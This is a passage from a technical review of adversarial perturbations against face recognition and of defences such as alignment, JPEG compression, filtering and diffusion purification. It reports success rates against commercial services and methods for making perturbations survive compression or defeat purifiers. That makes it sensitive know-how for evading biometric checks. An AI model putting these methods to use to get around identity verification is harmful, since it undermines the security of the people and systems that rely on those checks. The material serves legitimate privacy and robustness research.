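On the newer models, MI-FGSM lost 90% to 98% of its success and the face-concentrated attack lost 20% to 69%. Including alignment more than made up for the loss in every case.

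The precise form of alignment made little difference. In a separate run against the ResNet-50 model, MI-FGSM succeeded on 41.3% of whole images but on 3.0% to 6.3% of aligned crops, across four variants of the template. Its success rate was 3.7% both with InsightFace's own software and with a plain bounding-box crop. The researchers had expected the rate for the bounding-box crop to fall between those for the whole image and the aligned crop.

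A perturbation optimised only for aligned crops is less successful on whole images. Against ResNet-100, MI-FGSM optimised this way succeeded on 75.3% of aligned crops and 51.7% of whole images, while the mixed version succeeded on 60.3% and 70.7%. The mixed version therefore suits an attacker who does not know which kind of input the system uses.

Commercial services conceal their front ends, so they are a useful check on laboratory results. On 99 photographs, MI-FGSM succeeded in 72.0% of laboratory tests on whole images, 13.0% of those on aligned crops and 13.1% of those against Face++, a commercial service. Optimising with alignment raised MI-FGSM's success rate on Face++ to 56.6% and that of the face-concentrated attack from 61.6% to 88.9%. The close match for MI-FGSM suggests that aligned crops predict real performance better than whole images do, although some of the gap between laboratory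 and service must also come from Face++'s different recogniser.

Amazon Rekognition showed the same pattern on about 100 photographs. At a similarity threshold of 80, which Amazon documents for a match, optimising with alignment raised MI-FGSM's success rate from 8% to 54% and the face-concentrated attack's from 18% to 74%. At a threshold of 10, the attacks optimised with alignment succeeded in only 9% and 21% of cases. None of 300 pairs of different people scored above 10, so a false-accept rate of 1% does not determine which threshold to use.

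Cherepanova and colleagues had reported much stronger results in 2021. They altered the stored photographs of 100 people and then searched for those people using unaltered pictures. Rekognition listed the right person among its 50 closest matches in 2.4% of searches, compared with 95.4% before the attack. Microsoft's Azure Face put the right person first in 0.1% of searches, compared with 90.5%.

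Those results did not fully hold for full-size photographs. In a smaller test with ten people, Rekognition still listed the right person among the top 50 in 32.5% of searches at LowKey's strongest setting and 94.5% at the weakest. Azure's recognition rate was 0% at the strongest setting and 75.5% at the weakest. Cherepanova and colleagues attribute the difference to the services' own detection, alignment and rescaling, which affect large images more. With only five stored pictures per person, Rekognition's rate at the strongest setting fell from 32.5% to 11%.

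An altered portrait may also have to work for years, because the person who posted it cannot update copies that others have already collected. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) notes that users of tools such as LowKey depend on the perturbations transferring to other recognisers. A later revision of *Ulixes* (2020), which describes another privacy method, cites research in which LowKey failed when the operator of a face recognition system could wait for better recognisers or train one to resist the perturbations.

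### What carries over to impersonation

The resampling grid should also affect impersonation attacks. If a new grid cancels or reverses the changes that reach the recogniser, it disrupts the perturbation whatever the attacker's goal. But neither study scored noise-based impersonation attacks on both whole images and aligned crops, which would have tested this.

Parlayıcı and colleagues tested the make-up methods AMT-GAN and DiffAM. With correct thresholds, AMT-GAN's success rate was 14.1% on whole images and 12.8% on aligned crops, a difference that could be due to chance. DiffAM's success rate was 8.1 points higher on aligned crops, almost entirely because of MobileFace. A half-pixel shift lowered either method's success rate by at most 2 points, so these attacks evidently do not depend on the exact pixel grid. This result is little evidence about finer noise patterns.

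Misplaced landmarks should not help an impersonator, because they make a face less similar to its original without making it more similar to the person being impersonated.

Dodging rates do not carry over to impersonation, because the two goals involve different comparisons. *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) points out that one image can match two people. If two people's embeddings are at right angles, their similarity is 0, but an embedding halfway between them has a similarity of 0.71 to both, far above the ArcFace threshold of 0.284. In black-box tests, most images that impersonated the target still matched the attacker.

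A perturbation that stops a recogniser from identifying someone (dodging) does not necessarily make them pass as a chosen target (impersonation). Yang and colleagues generated TIP-IM images using ArcFace and tested them on another recogniser, CosFace. The right person was kept out of first place in 84.0% of searches, but one of the ten target people came first in only 11.4%. The faces were aligned in both cases, so the gap reflects how much harder it is to be matched to a particular person than to avoid being matched to oneself.

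Even so, alignment does not rule out impersonation on a commercial service. Yang and colleagues also tested 20 photographs on a face search service run by Tencent. Before the attack, the service ranked the right person first for all 20. Afterwards, one of the target people came first in 6 searches and in the top five in 16. The test was small, and the attacker could succeed by matching any of ten people, whereas someone trying to get into a particular account has only one target.

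## Filters and compression as noise removal

Alignment and resizing weaken some perturbations by accident. An operator can also add a step meant to remove them, such as blurring or JPEG compression. Engineers developed most of these tools to clean up camera noise or save storage space. But an attacker chooses every change in a perturbation for its effect on the recogniser, so the perturbation is not random like camera noise.

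A filter treats a given pattern of pixel values the same way whether noise or an attack caused it. Suppose a filter replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 square around it. Independent random errors of about 8 brightness levels shrink to about 2.7, and a checkerboard of +8 and -8 shrinks to 0.9. But if an attack raises all nine pixels by 8, the average also rises by 8. A blur therefore weakens fine patterns and leaves coarse ones, and the attacker can choose how fine to make the pattern.

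### Five operations and what they discard

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. A neighbour *i* pixels across and *j* pixels down gets a weight proportional to

exp(−(*i*² + *j*²) / 2σ²)

where σ sets the width of the blur. With σ = 1, a pattern of stripes that repeats every 4 pixels keeps 29% of its strength, and one that repeats every 20 pixels keeps 95%. The blur discards fine texture and softens edges.

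A median filter sorts the values in a small square and keeps the middle one. Suppose an attacker changes the central pixel of this square from 100 to 180:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 102 | 101 |
| 99 | **180** | 103 |
| 100 | 101 | 98 |

In order, the values are 98, 99, 100, 100, 101, 101, 102, 103 and 180. The median is the fifth, 101, so the filter brings the pixel back to within one level of its original value. An average would have given 109. The median filter keeps most edges sharp but removes isolated dots, thin lines and small corners.

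A median filter does much less against a perturbation that covers the whole face. If FGSM changes every pixel of an evenly grey area from 100 to either 92 or 108, the median of any nine pixels is also 92 or 108. The filter makes the pattern coarser, but every pixel is still wrong by 8 levels.

Bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values to fewer levels. With 4 bits there are 16 levels, 17 apart, and the formula is

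*x*′ = 17 · round(*x* / 17)

If pixel values are rounded to the nearest multiple of 17, an attack that raises a pixel from 100 to 108 has no effect, because both values round to 102. But if the pixel starts at 105, the same attack raises it to 113, and the rounded value goes from 102 to 119, so the change grows from 8 levels to 17. Of the 17 possible starting positions between rounding points, 9 erase an 8-level change and 8 enlarge it, so the average change is still 8 levels. Under the weighted-sum explanation of adversarial images, the total effect on the recogniser would on average stay the same. Rounding also discards gentle shading and leaves visible bands on cheeks and foreheads.

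JPEG compression separates brightness from colour, usually stores the colour at lower resolution, and divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. For each block it computes how strongly 64 wave patterns are present, from flat to very fine:

*F*(*u*, *v*) = ¼ *c*(*u*) *c*(*v*) Σ *f*(*x*, *y*) cos((2*x* + 1)*u*π/16) cos((2*y* + 1)*v*π/16)

The sum runs over the block's pixels *f*(*x*, *y*), and *c* is 1/√2 when its index is 0, and 1 otherwise. JPEG then rounds each *F* to a multiple of a step size *q*, which causes most of the loss. The example table for brightness in the JPEG standard has steps of 11 or 12 for the broadest waves and 99 for the finest. If a perturbation adds 40 to the finest wave and the face had none of that wave, rounding removes the addition, whereas 36 of the 40 would remain in a broad wave with a step of 12. Common software uses this table at a quality setting of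 50 and halves the steps at 75.

Total-variation minimisation looks for a simpler picture that still resembles the original. Total variation is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of 100, 116, 100, 116 has a total variation of 48, whereas a flat row has none. A single edge from 100 to 116 has a total variation of 16, whether it is sharp or gradual, so the method can remove fine ripples without blurring strong edges. The version in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) keeps a random half of the pixels and finds the picture *z* that minimises

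‖*X* ⊙ (*z* − *x*)‖ + λ · TV(*z*)

*X* is 1 for each pixel kept and 0 for the rest, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and λ sets the weight given to simplicity. This method flattens details such as skin texture.

### Early defences for object classifiers

The first tests of these defences used classifiers of everyday objects. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016), Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy attacked one such classifier with FGSM and then compressed the images at quality 75. The classifier was right on 58% of unaltered images.

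| Budget | Accuracy under attack | After JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% |

JPEG compression reversed most of the damage at the smallest perturbation budget but little of it at the larger ones, although even those perturbations were barely visible. When the changes JPEG had made at the smallest budget were shuffled to random positions and added to the attacked images, accuracy fell to 7%. The benefit therefore depended on how JPEG's changes fit the picture, and not simply on disturbing the perturbation.

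*The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that JPEG 2000 protected better than JPEG, especially at high compression. It attributes the gain mainly to the loss of fine detail.

Guo and colleagues compared several transformations, including JPEG at quality 75, 3-bit colour and total-variation minimisation. With total-variation minimisation, an ordinary classifier correctly classified 30% to 40% of attacked images, compared with 76% of unaltered ones. Retraining the classifier on transformed images made every defence much more effective, as long as the attacker used the old classifier. When the attacker had the retrained classifier, JPEG and 3-bit colour were weak defences, even though the attacker did not know about the transformation. Total-variation minimisation did better, with 31% to 48% of attacked images classified correctly, but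 accuracy on unaltered images was only 66%.

The paper argues that a good defence should be random and hard to differentiate, so that an attacker cannot include it in the gradient calculation. The paper therefore predicts that median filters will fail, because gradients pass through them. Attackers have since learned to approximate the gradients of defences that are hard to differentiate.

These defences entered the face recognition literature with little evidence from faces. In their survey of face verification, Kilany and Mahfouz list two typical studies of defence by transformation, both of which used general images. Results for objects may not carry over to faces. A dog is still easy to recognise in a blurred image, but a face recogniser has to tell apart thousands of people by small details that blurring can remove.

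### Compressing faces to a kilobyte

The most extensive test on faces comes from Hurtik and Sochor, who studied how to fit a portrait into the barcode of an identity document. They compressed aligned crops to 1,024 or 512 bytes. An uncompressed 112-pixel crop takes 37,632 bytes, so they shrank it by a factor of about 37 or 74, far more than a website compresses an uploaded photograph.

The three attacks use no knowledge of the recogniser and no queries to it. The first replaces the crop's finest detail with crafted noise and needs no model. The second uses a small network trained on 3,854 pictures of 400 other people as a substitute for the recogniser, and the third uses CLIP, a general-purpose image model. The largest allowed change was 0.03, 0.06 or 0.10 of the pixel range (about 8, 15 or 26 levels).

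At the middle budget, the fine-detail attack and the small network each lowered the similarity between a crop and its altered copy from 1 to 0.63, averaged over four recognisers, while CLIP lowered it to 0.76. These attacks are much weaker than LowKey, which lowered the similarity to -0.58 with full knowledge of the recogniser.

To measure how much of the attack remains after compression, the researchers compressed both the unaltered and the altered crop, compared each with the uncompressed original, and took the difference between the two similarities. Without compression, this difference is 0.37 for the fine-detail attack at the middle budget. The table lists the difference after compression alongside ArcFace's equal-error rate on compressed but unaltered faces. The last row is the researchers' own codec (a program that compresses and restores images), a neural network trained to preserve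 identity.

| Codec | Equal-error rate, 1,024 bytes | Attack left, 1,024 bytes | Attack left, 512 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG 2000 | 3.23% | 0.069 | 0.005 |
| JPEG | 0.25% | 0.261 | 0.056 |
| AVIF | 0.09% | 0.301 | 0.139 |
| WebP | 0.09% | 0.305 | 0.261 |
| Identity-preserving codec | 0.14% | 0.333 | 0.350 |

At 1,024 bytes, JPEG 2000 removed about four fifths of the attack and had by far the highest error rate. The identity-preserving codec removed only a tenth. Hurtik and Sochor conclude that the more detail a codec discards, the more of the perturbation it removes and the less of the identity it preserves. At 1,024 bytes that conclusion rests largely on JPEG 2000, because the other four codecs all have low error rates and leave most of the attack in place.

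The contrast is clearer at 512 bytes, where the error rate was 19.5% for JPEG 2000, 33.4% for JPEG and 0.22% for the identity-preserving codec. JPEG's apparent success against the attack means little at this size, because a codec that removes the person's identity from the two pictures being compared leaves hardly any difference between them. In a separate analysis of 300 portraits, the typical similarity between a face and its 512-byte JPEG was 0.05.

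The same measure can hide a problem at 1,024 bytes. For larger crops of 224 pixels, JPEG 2000 left unaltered faces with a typical similarity of 0.585 to their originals. The fine-detail attack alone had left a similarity of 0.63. If the smaller crops behave similarly, compression moved the embedding further than the attack did.

Like misplaced landmarks, the lost detail can help someone avoid a match but does not help them impersonate another person. The study covers only attacks that move a face away from its own identity, and it does not report how many altered faces would fall below a matching threshold.

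Larger perturbations survived better, as in the 2016 experiment with objects. JPEG compression at 1,024 bytes left 57% of the fine-detail attack's effect at the smallest budget, 71% at the middle one and 80% at the largest. The fineness of the pattern predicted survival less reliably. JPEG left only 41% of the CLIP attack's effect at the middle budget, although the researchers thought this attack might survive more easily because its changes are less concentrated in fine detail.

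A second collection, of 2,000 portraits taken in uncontrolled conditions, gave much the same ranking of codecs. The researchers did not test an attacker who adapts the attack to the codec. They point out that a codec used in identity documents would be a public standard, so such an attacker could study it.

### What filters cost genuine users

Hurtik and Sochor also measured the effect on unaltered faces of three noise-removal filters designed to preserve edges. A bilateral filter averages only neighbouring pixels of similar brightness, non-local means averages patches that look alike even if they are some distance apart, and the third filter is a mild one. For comparison, the table includes a step that reduces colour but leaves brightness detail unchanged.

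| Operation | Similarity to unfiltered face | Equal-error rate, ArcFace | Equal-error rate, EdgeFace-XS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.04% | 0.39% |
| Reduced colour | 0.990 | 0.04% | 0.38% |
| Bilateral | 0.889 | 0.11% | 0.63% |
| Edge-preserving | 0.818 | 0.38% | 1.26% |
| Non-local means | 0.798 | 0.28% | 1.33% |

Non-local means filtering multiplied ArcFace's equal-error rate by seven, and the edge-preserving filter multiplied it by more than nine. The rates are still low, and an operator worried about attacks might accept them, but they are measured at a fairly loose threshold. At the stricter thresholds that secure systems use, a drop in similarity tends to make the system reject more genuine matches, as the misalignment tests on ArcFace showed.

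The experiment included no attacks, so it shows how much these filters reduce accuracy but not how well they protect against attacks. It used existing recognisers without retraining them on filtered faces. Retraining might recover some accuracy, as it did for object classifiers, but the operator would have to recalibrate the threshold either way.

A filter's effect on attacks and on accuracy also depends on whether it is applied before or after alignment. If alignment shrinks the face by a factor of five, a 3 by 3 filter on the original photograph covers less than one pixel of the crop. It barely affects any pattern coarse enough to survive proper resizing, and for the same reason it reduces accuracy little. It is useful mainly when the resize function skips pixels, which image-scaling attacks exploit. The same filter applied to the crop covers 25 times as much of the face and removes detail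 that the recogniser uses.

### Perturbations made to survive JPEG

Photographs pass through JPEG compression whenever people upload or send them, so attackers have good reason to prepare for it. *Improving the JPEG-resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that makes the perturbation smoother. At each step, the method halves the size of the image, computes the gradient, changes the small image and enlarges it again. The resulting perturbation contains little of the fine detail that JPEG discards, and the attacker does not need to know the quality setting.

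The impersonation test used 1,000 pairs of different people from CelebA-HQ, a nominal perturbation budget of 10 levels and a threshold set for a false-accept rate of 1 in 1,000. The perturbations were built on one recogniser and tested on others. The table compares a plain iterative attack with its smoothed version.

| Recogniser | Attack | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
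| MobileFace | Plain | 84.1% | 77.6% | 73.6% | 58.4% |
| MobileFace | Smoothed | 88.7% | 86.6% | 81.5% | 69.2% |
| IR152 | Plain | 40.3% | 35.3% | 31.1% | 22.9% |
| IR152 | Smoothed | 56.3% | 54.4% | 49.0% | 33.9% |
| FaceNet | Plain | 15.4% | 13.6% | 12.7% | 9.7% |
| FaceNet | Smoothed | 23.2% | 21.0% | 18.3% | 15.1% |

Even the plain attack lost only about a tenth of its success under compression at quality 75. At quality 25, it lost 31% to 43%, and the smoothed version did not do much better, losing 22% to 40%. Most of the smoothed attack's advantage existed before compression, because smoother perturbations transfer better between recognisers. The comparison may also overstate that advantage, because the published algorithm shrinks and enlarges the whole picture at every step and never enforces the perturbation budget, so the face itself loses detail as well.

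*Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) aims at dodging. To find which detail a recogniser relies on, the researchers first split face images into 112 frequency bands, from coarse to fine, and removed one at a time. Removing one of the first 20 bands reduced accuracy most, and removing one of bands 20 to 40 also reduced it noticeably. JPEG compression mainly weakened the bands above 50.

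Any fixed filter has difficulty removing a perturbation from the frequency bands that the recogniser depends on. JPEG leaves these coarse and medium bands mostly intact, so a perturbation placed there survives compression. A stronger filter could remove it, but it would also remove the features that identify people.

Deleting the fine detail from a finished perturbation weakens it. Zhang and colleagues instead changed the substitute models. They trained two on adversarial images, one more heavily than the other, which made the models rely on coarse and medium detail. Gradients from such models produce perturbations in the same frequency bands. The table gives success rates on Labeled Faces in the Wild with perturbations limited to 16/255.

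| Attack | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine bands deleted | 68.0% | 70.7% | 67.6% |
| LowKey | 83.4% | 80.7% | 78.7% |
| Coarse and medium bands | 96.9% | 96.3% | 95.9% |

The recogniser under attack was trained on the same photographs as the substitute models, which makes transfer easier. Against six recognisers trained on other collections, the new method succeeded in 80% to 90% of cases without compression. With a smaller perturbation budget of 8/255, its success rate against those six fell to between 20% and 45%.

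Some attackers build JPEG into the optimisation instead. The two studies disagree about how well this works when the attacker guesses the wrong JPEG quality. Guo, Zhou and colleagues found that an attack designed for quality 25 could do worse than a plain one at higher qualities. Zhang and colleagues give the same warning, but in their results an attack designed for quality 75 lost less than 4 points at quality 50.

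Ordinary JPEG compression appears to give commercial systems little protection against attacks. On Face++, the plain momentum attack succeeded in 23.3% of cases without compression, 20.4% at quality 75 and 24.3% at quality 50. The best low-frequency attack succeeded in 72.7%, 74.5% and 74.3% of cases, respectively. Compression may have removed part of each perturbation while also making the faces slightly harder to recognise.

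### Filters against recent privacy tools

Researchers who develop portrait protections now often test them against filters that a hostile operator could apply to collected photographs. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) tested its method against Gaussian filters of 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 pixels and a 5 by 5 averaging filter. Protection fell slightly but stayed fairly high. The method is mainly designed to withstand a stronger kind of cleaning, in which an image generator redraws the face.

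*AEGIS* (Wolkiewicz, Pechko and colleagues, 2025) protects animated 3D models of a person's head by changing their surface colours. After JPEG compression or blur, median, bilateral, total-variation or bit-depth filtering, recognisers still matched almost none of the protected heads to the real person. The perturbation has to work from many camera angles, and the optimisation averages over five random views at each step. This probably favours broad patterns that do not depend on exact pixels, and filters leave such patterns intact.

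*Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) computes one perturbation per person and adds it to all of that person's photographs. The protection that remained after random noise, Gaussian blur and JPEG compression varied with both the recogniser and the operation. The method makes larger changes in finely detailed areas, where people are less likely to notice them, but blur removes fine detail first.

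## Learned purification

Unlike a fixed filter, a network trained on many clean faces can replace the photograph with a similar picture that resembles its training data. If the perturbation looks like nothing in that data, the replacement should lack it. For face recognition, however, the replacement must also show the same person.

### Autoencoders and Defense-GAN

A denoising autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder *E* condenses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder *D* turns the list back into an image. During training, engineers add random noise *n* to a clean image *x* and adjust both networks to minimise

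‖*D*(*E*(*x* + *n*)) − *x*‖²

Denoising autoencoders compress a face image into a list of numbers too short to record every pixel, so they keep the information needed to reconstruct the face and discard the rest. However, they have been trained only on random noise, and an attacker can treat them as extra layers of the recogniser and attack the combined network.

Defense-GAN, which Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa published in 2018, limits the output more strictly. It uses the generator *G* of a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of random numbers *z* into a realistic image. The defence searches for the *z* that minimises

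‖*G*(*z*) − *x*‖²

and passes *G*(*z*) on in place of the photograph *x*. This projects the photograph onto the set of images that the generator can produce. A noise pattern outside that set disappears, but so does a scar or an unusual nose if the generator cannot draw it. GANs often cover only part of the variety in their training data. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, mention this as one of the usual explanations for the weak results of earlier purifiers.

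### DiffPure step by step

Nie and colleagues propose DiffPure, which cleans a photograph using a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. The model is trained on clean images with varying amounts of added noise and learns to remove the noise a little at a time. It can create a new picture from pure noise, but in DiffPure it starts from a noisy version of the photograph being cleaned.

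The first step mixes the altered photograph *x*ₐ with random noise *n*, up to a chosen time *t* between 0 and 1:

*x*(*t*) = √α(*t*) · *x*ₐ + √(1 − α(*t*)) · *n*

Here α(*t*) falls from 1 to almost 0 as *t* rises, so the picture fades and the noise grows. The second step runs the diffusion model backwards from *t* to 0. At each small time step, the network estimates which change would make the picture more probable, applies part of that change and adds a little fresh noise. The cleaned picture then goes to the existing classifier or recogniser, which needs no retraining.

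The result depends on *t*. The next table uses a common noise schedule, which *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) describes. The schedule has 1,000 steps, so *t* = 0.1 means 100 steps. The variance of the added noise rises evenly from 0.0001 in the first step to 0.02 in the last. Pixel values run from -1 to 1. The fourth column gives the noise in brightness levels after restoring the picture's original contrast.

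| Steps | Picture multiplied by | Noise multiplied by | Noise in brightness levels | Noise relative to an 8-level perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.985 | 0.170 | 22 | 2.8 times |
| 100 | 0.947 | 0.321 | 43 | 5.4 times |
| 200 | 0.812 | 0.584 | 92 | 11 times |
| 300 | 0.630 | 0.777 | 157 | 20 times |
| 400 | 0.442 | 0.897 | 259 | 32 times |
| 500 | 0.280 | 0.960 | 437 | 55 times |

After 100 steps, the noise at each pixel is more than five times as strong as the perturbation. Facial features survive if they cover enough pixels for the noise to average out. Averaged over 400 pixels, the noise is only about 2 levels, so the shading of a cheek remains clear. Over 4 pixels it is still 22 levels, which can hide a small mole or the exact edge of an eyelid. After 500 steps, the noise is 22 levels even when averaged over 400 pixels.

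The same averaging also helps the attacker. A perturbation of 8 levels forms a single pattern across all 37,632 values of a crop. If someone who knew that pattern summed its contribution over the whole crop, the total would be about 36 times the typical noise in that sum after 100 steps, and still 3.6 times after 500. The noise therefore hides the perturbation at each pixel but does not erase it from the crop as a whole. Whether the perturbation is removed depends on how the denoising network treats what remains.

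Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and altered images come steadily closer as *t* grows, which favours a large *t*. They also prove an upper limit on the distance between the purified and the clean picture, but this limit grows with *t*, which favours a small one. For a 112-pixel crop after 100 steps, the limit allows a distance of more than 90, whereas the 8-level perturbation has a length of 12, so it does not guarantee that purification brings a picture closer to the original.

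In the tests on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles, the best *t* was between 0.075 and 0.15, depending on the attack.

### Tests on faces

DiffPure's face experiments used CelebA-HQ to test attribute classifiers, not face recognition. One classifier detected eyeglasses and the other detected smiling. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16/255. Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with an autoencoder and with three ways of finding a GAN image that matches the photograph. The "search" version resembles Defense-GAN, while the "encoder" version uses an extra network to predict *z* directly.

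| Purifier | Eyeglasses, unaltered | Eyeglasses, attacked | Smiling, unaltered | Smiling, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 99.4% | 0.0% | 93.6% | 0.0% |
| GAN, search | 97.8% | 10.8% | 93.5% | 3.4% |
| GAN, encoder and search | 99.4% | 26.4% | 93.7% | 0.8% |
| GAN, encoder | 94.0% | 75.0% | 90.6% | 40.4% |
| DiffPure, *t* = 0.4 | 93.9% | 89.5% | 89.8% | 55.7% |
| DiffPure, *t* = 0.5 | 93.8% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 59.1% |

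The purifiers that did best on unaltered photographs did worst under attack, probably because a faithful copy of the photograph includes the perturbation. DiffPure did better under attack, but at 400 and 500 steps, which preserve little fine detail. Its accuracy under attack was more than 30 points lower for smiles, which are subtle, than for eyeglasses, which are large and easy to redraw. Identity depends on even finer details, so these results are little evidence of whether a purified face would match its owner.

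More recent studies measure identity, though indirectly. *Fragile by Design* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four methods that alter portraits to stop DreamBooth, a technique for teaching an image generator to depict a particular person. The researchers purified the altered portraits, trained the generator on them and used ArcFace to compare the generated faces with the real person. For purification, they used DiffPure, run for only 50 steps, GrIDPure, which repeats a light denoising pass on overlapping patches, and a pair of edge-preserving filters.

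| Protection | No cleaning | Filters | DiffPure | GrIDPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| SimAC | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| DisDiff | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| HF-ADB | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The similarity was 0.69 with unaltered portraits, so light purification undid most of the protection and kept the person recognisable. The two filters worked about as well as the diffusion models, except against Anti-DreamBooth. These figures come from 30 generated pictures of one person, but a second person showed the same trend.

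Purification was less complete against a newer protection of the same kind, described in *Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics* (2026). The protection lowered face similarity from 0.498 to 0.220, and DiffPure raised it to 0.375, recovering a little over half of the loss. Both studies concern perturbations aimed at image generators, and perturbations aimed at recognisers may behave differently.

In *OODFace*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested three image-restoration models, one each based on a GAN, a transformer and a diffusion model. The images had natural damage, such as fog, blur, occlusion and sensor noise, rather than adversarial changes. Restoration helped with some kinds of damage, especially noise, and helped weak recognisers most. With other kinds, it interfered with the features the recogniser uses and lowered accuracy. The overall gains were limited.

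DiffPure must remove all the noise it adds, because leftover noise can itself impair recognition. In the same benchmark, Gaussian noise reduced the recogniser TopoFR's accuracy on pairs of faces from 99.8% to 82.2%, averaged over five levels of severity, where guessing would give 50%. Tencent's commercial service rejected 49% of the samples.

### Processing time and lost matches

Denoising is slow because the network has to run once per step. On an Nvidia V100 graphics card, Nie and colleagues needed 0.055 seconds to classify a CIFAR-10 image without purification and 10.6 seconds with it at *t* = 0.1. The time grew in proportion to *t*, so at that speed the *t* = 0.4 they used for faces would take more than 40 seconds. Chen and colleagues report 4 to 9 seconds per portrait on a newer card.

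*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average speed-up of 44 times over earlier diffusion defences, which would cut a ten-second purification to about a quarter of a second. *LightPure* (2024) is designed for real-time purification on mobile devices.

Purification also causes some genuine users to lose matches, but good figures for faces seem to be missing. The closest measurement is for voice recognition, in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026). Purifying unaltered recordings raised the equal-error rate from 1.25% to 1.65% with one purifier and 1.75% with another, relative increases of 32% and 40%. The effect on face recognition could be smaller or larger.

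An operator can measure this effect on face recognition by purifying unaltered photographs, comparing them with other pictures of the same people and counting the rejections at a fixed threshold. A purified picture in which the detector finds no face should also count as a rejection. *AIFR* (2026), which recovers identity from portraits restyled with make-up or as anime, follows both rules when scoring its reconstructed faces. Quality scores and side-by-side pictures can't replace such a test, because a purified portrait can look excellent but show a different person.

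DiffPure also causes a problem for verification because it draws new random noise on every run, so the same photograph produces a slightly different embedding each time. A genuine user near the threshold may pass on one attempt and fail on the next. An attacker can exploit this by trying repeatedly. If an altered picture passes in 20% of runs, five attempts give a 67% chance of at least one success. Removing the randomness is difficult because it can weaken the defence. On CIFAR-10, a version of DiffPure with deterministic denoising scored 39.9% under attack, compared with 70.6% for the random version.

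### Were the early attacks strong enough?

Critics of diffusion purification object that its early tests used attacks too weak to reveal its failures. A serious attacker would compute the gradient through both the purifier and the classifier. This is difficult when the purifier runs a large network a hundred times, because standard backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every run.

For their main tests, Nie and colleagues computed the purifier's gradient with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation and needs little memory. For the comparisons on faces, they used an attack that replaces that gradient with a crude approximation.

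Lee and Kim found a better attack. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in a few large steps or many small ones, so they computed the gradient directly through a shortened purifier and used the resulting images against the full one. They ran 200 rounds of PGD and averaged each gradient over 20 random draws of the noise. The table shows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under increasingly strong attacks with a budget of 8/255. The last figure comes from Lee and Kim, and the others come from Nie and colleagues.

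| Attack | Accuracy with DiffPure |
|---|---|
| None | 89.0% |
| Built against the classifier alone | 89.6% |
| Approximate gradient | 81.4% |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, with the adjoint method | 70.6% |
| PGD with a direct gradient through a shortened purifier | 46.8% |

The defence looked perfect when the attacker ignored the purifier, but it failed on more than half of the images under the strongest attack. Without purification, the same classifier scored 0% even under the weakest attack in the table. *ADBM* (2024) later computed the full gradient without shortening the purifier and got almost the same accuracy for the purified classifier as under that strongest attack, 45.8%.

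Other purifiers had larger drops. The method in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which steers the denoising to keep the result close to the input, fell from 75.6% under the approximate gradient to 24.1%. DISCO, which does not use diffusion, fell from 47.2% to 0%.

Lee and Kim tested purification without guidance and with guidance that steers the result towards the input, measuring closeness in two ways. Their experiment is especially relevant to faces because this guidance is an obvious way to preserve a person's identity.

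| Guidance | Unaltered images | Approximate gradient | Direct gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Pixel difference | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| Structural similarity | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

Guidance improved accuracy on unaltered images and seemed harmless under the weaker attack, but the stronger attack showed that it also carries the perturbation into the purified image. An identity-preserving face purifier runs the same risk, because an attacker can exploit whatever ties its output to the input photograph.

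Lee and Kim did not repeat DiffPure's tests on eyeglasses and smiles. Those results still depend on the approximate gradient, which made DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 look about 35 points too high.

### The defenders' replies

Lee and Kim also proposed a fix, a purifier that makes eight passes, starting with four of 30 steps and ending with two of 125, and combines the results of ten complete runs. It scored 55.8% under the direct-gradient attack, 9 points more than DiffPure, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. But it runs the denoising network 4,700 times per image, compared with about 100 for DiffPure. A classifier trained on adversarial images scored 66.0% without a purifier.

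Adding a purifier to such a classifier made it worse. One classifier fell from 69.0% to 58.2% with 100 steps of noise and to 53.0% with 200. Nie and colleagues had found that the combination helped, but they tested it with the weaker gradient.

Other researchers changed the purifier itself. ADBM trains its diffusion model to turn noisy adversarial images into clean ones, whereas DiffPure's model was trained only on clean images with added noise. *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) omits the initial noise, which may change the image's content, and reports that this improves robustness.

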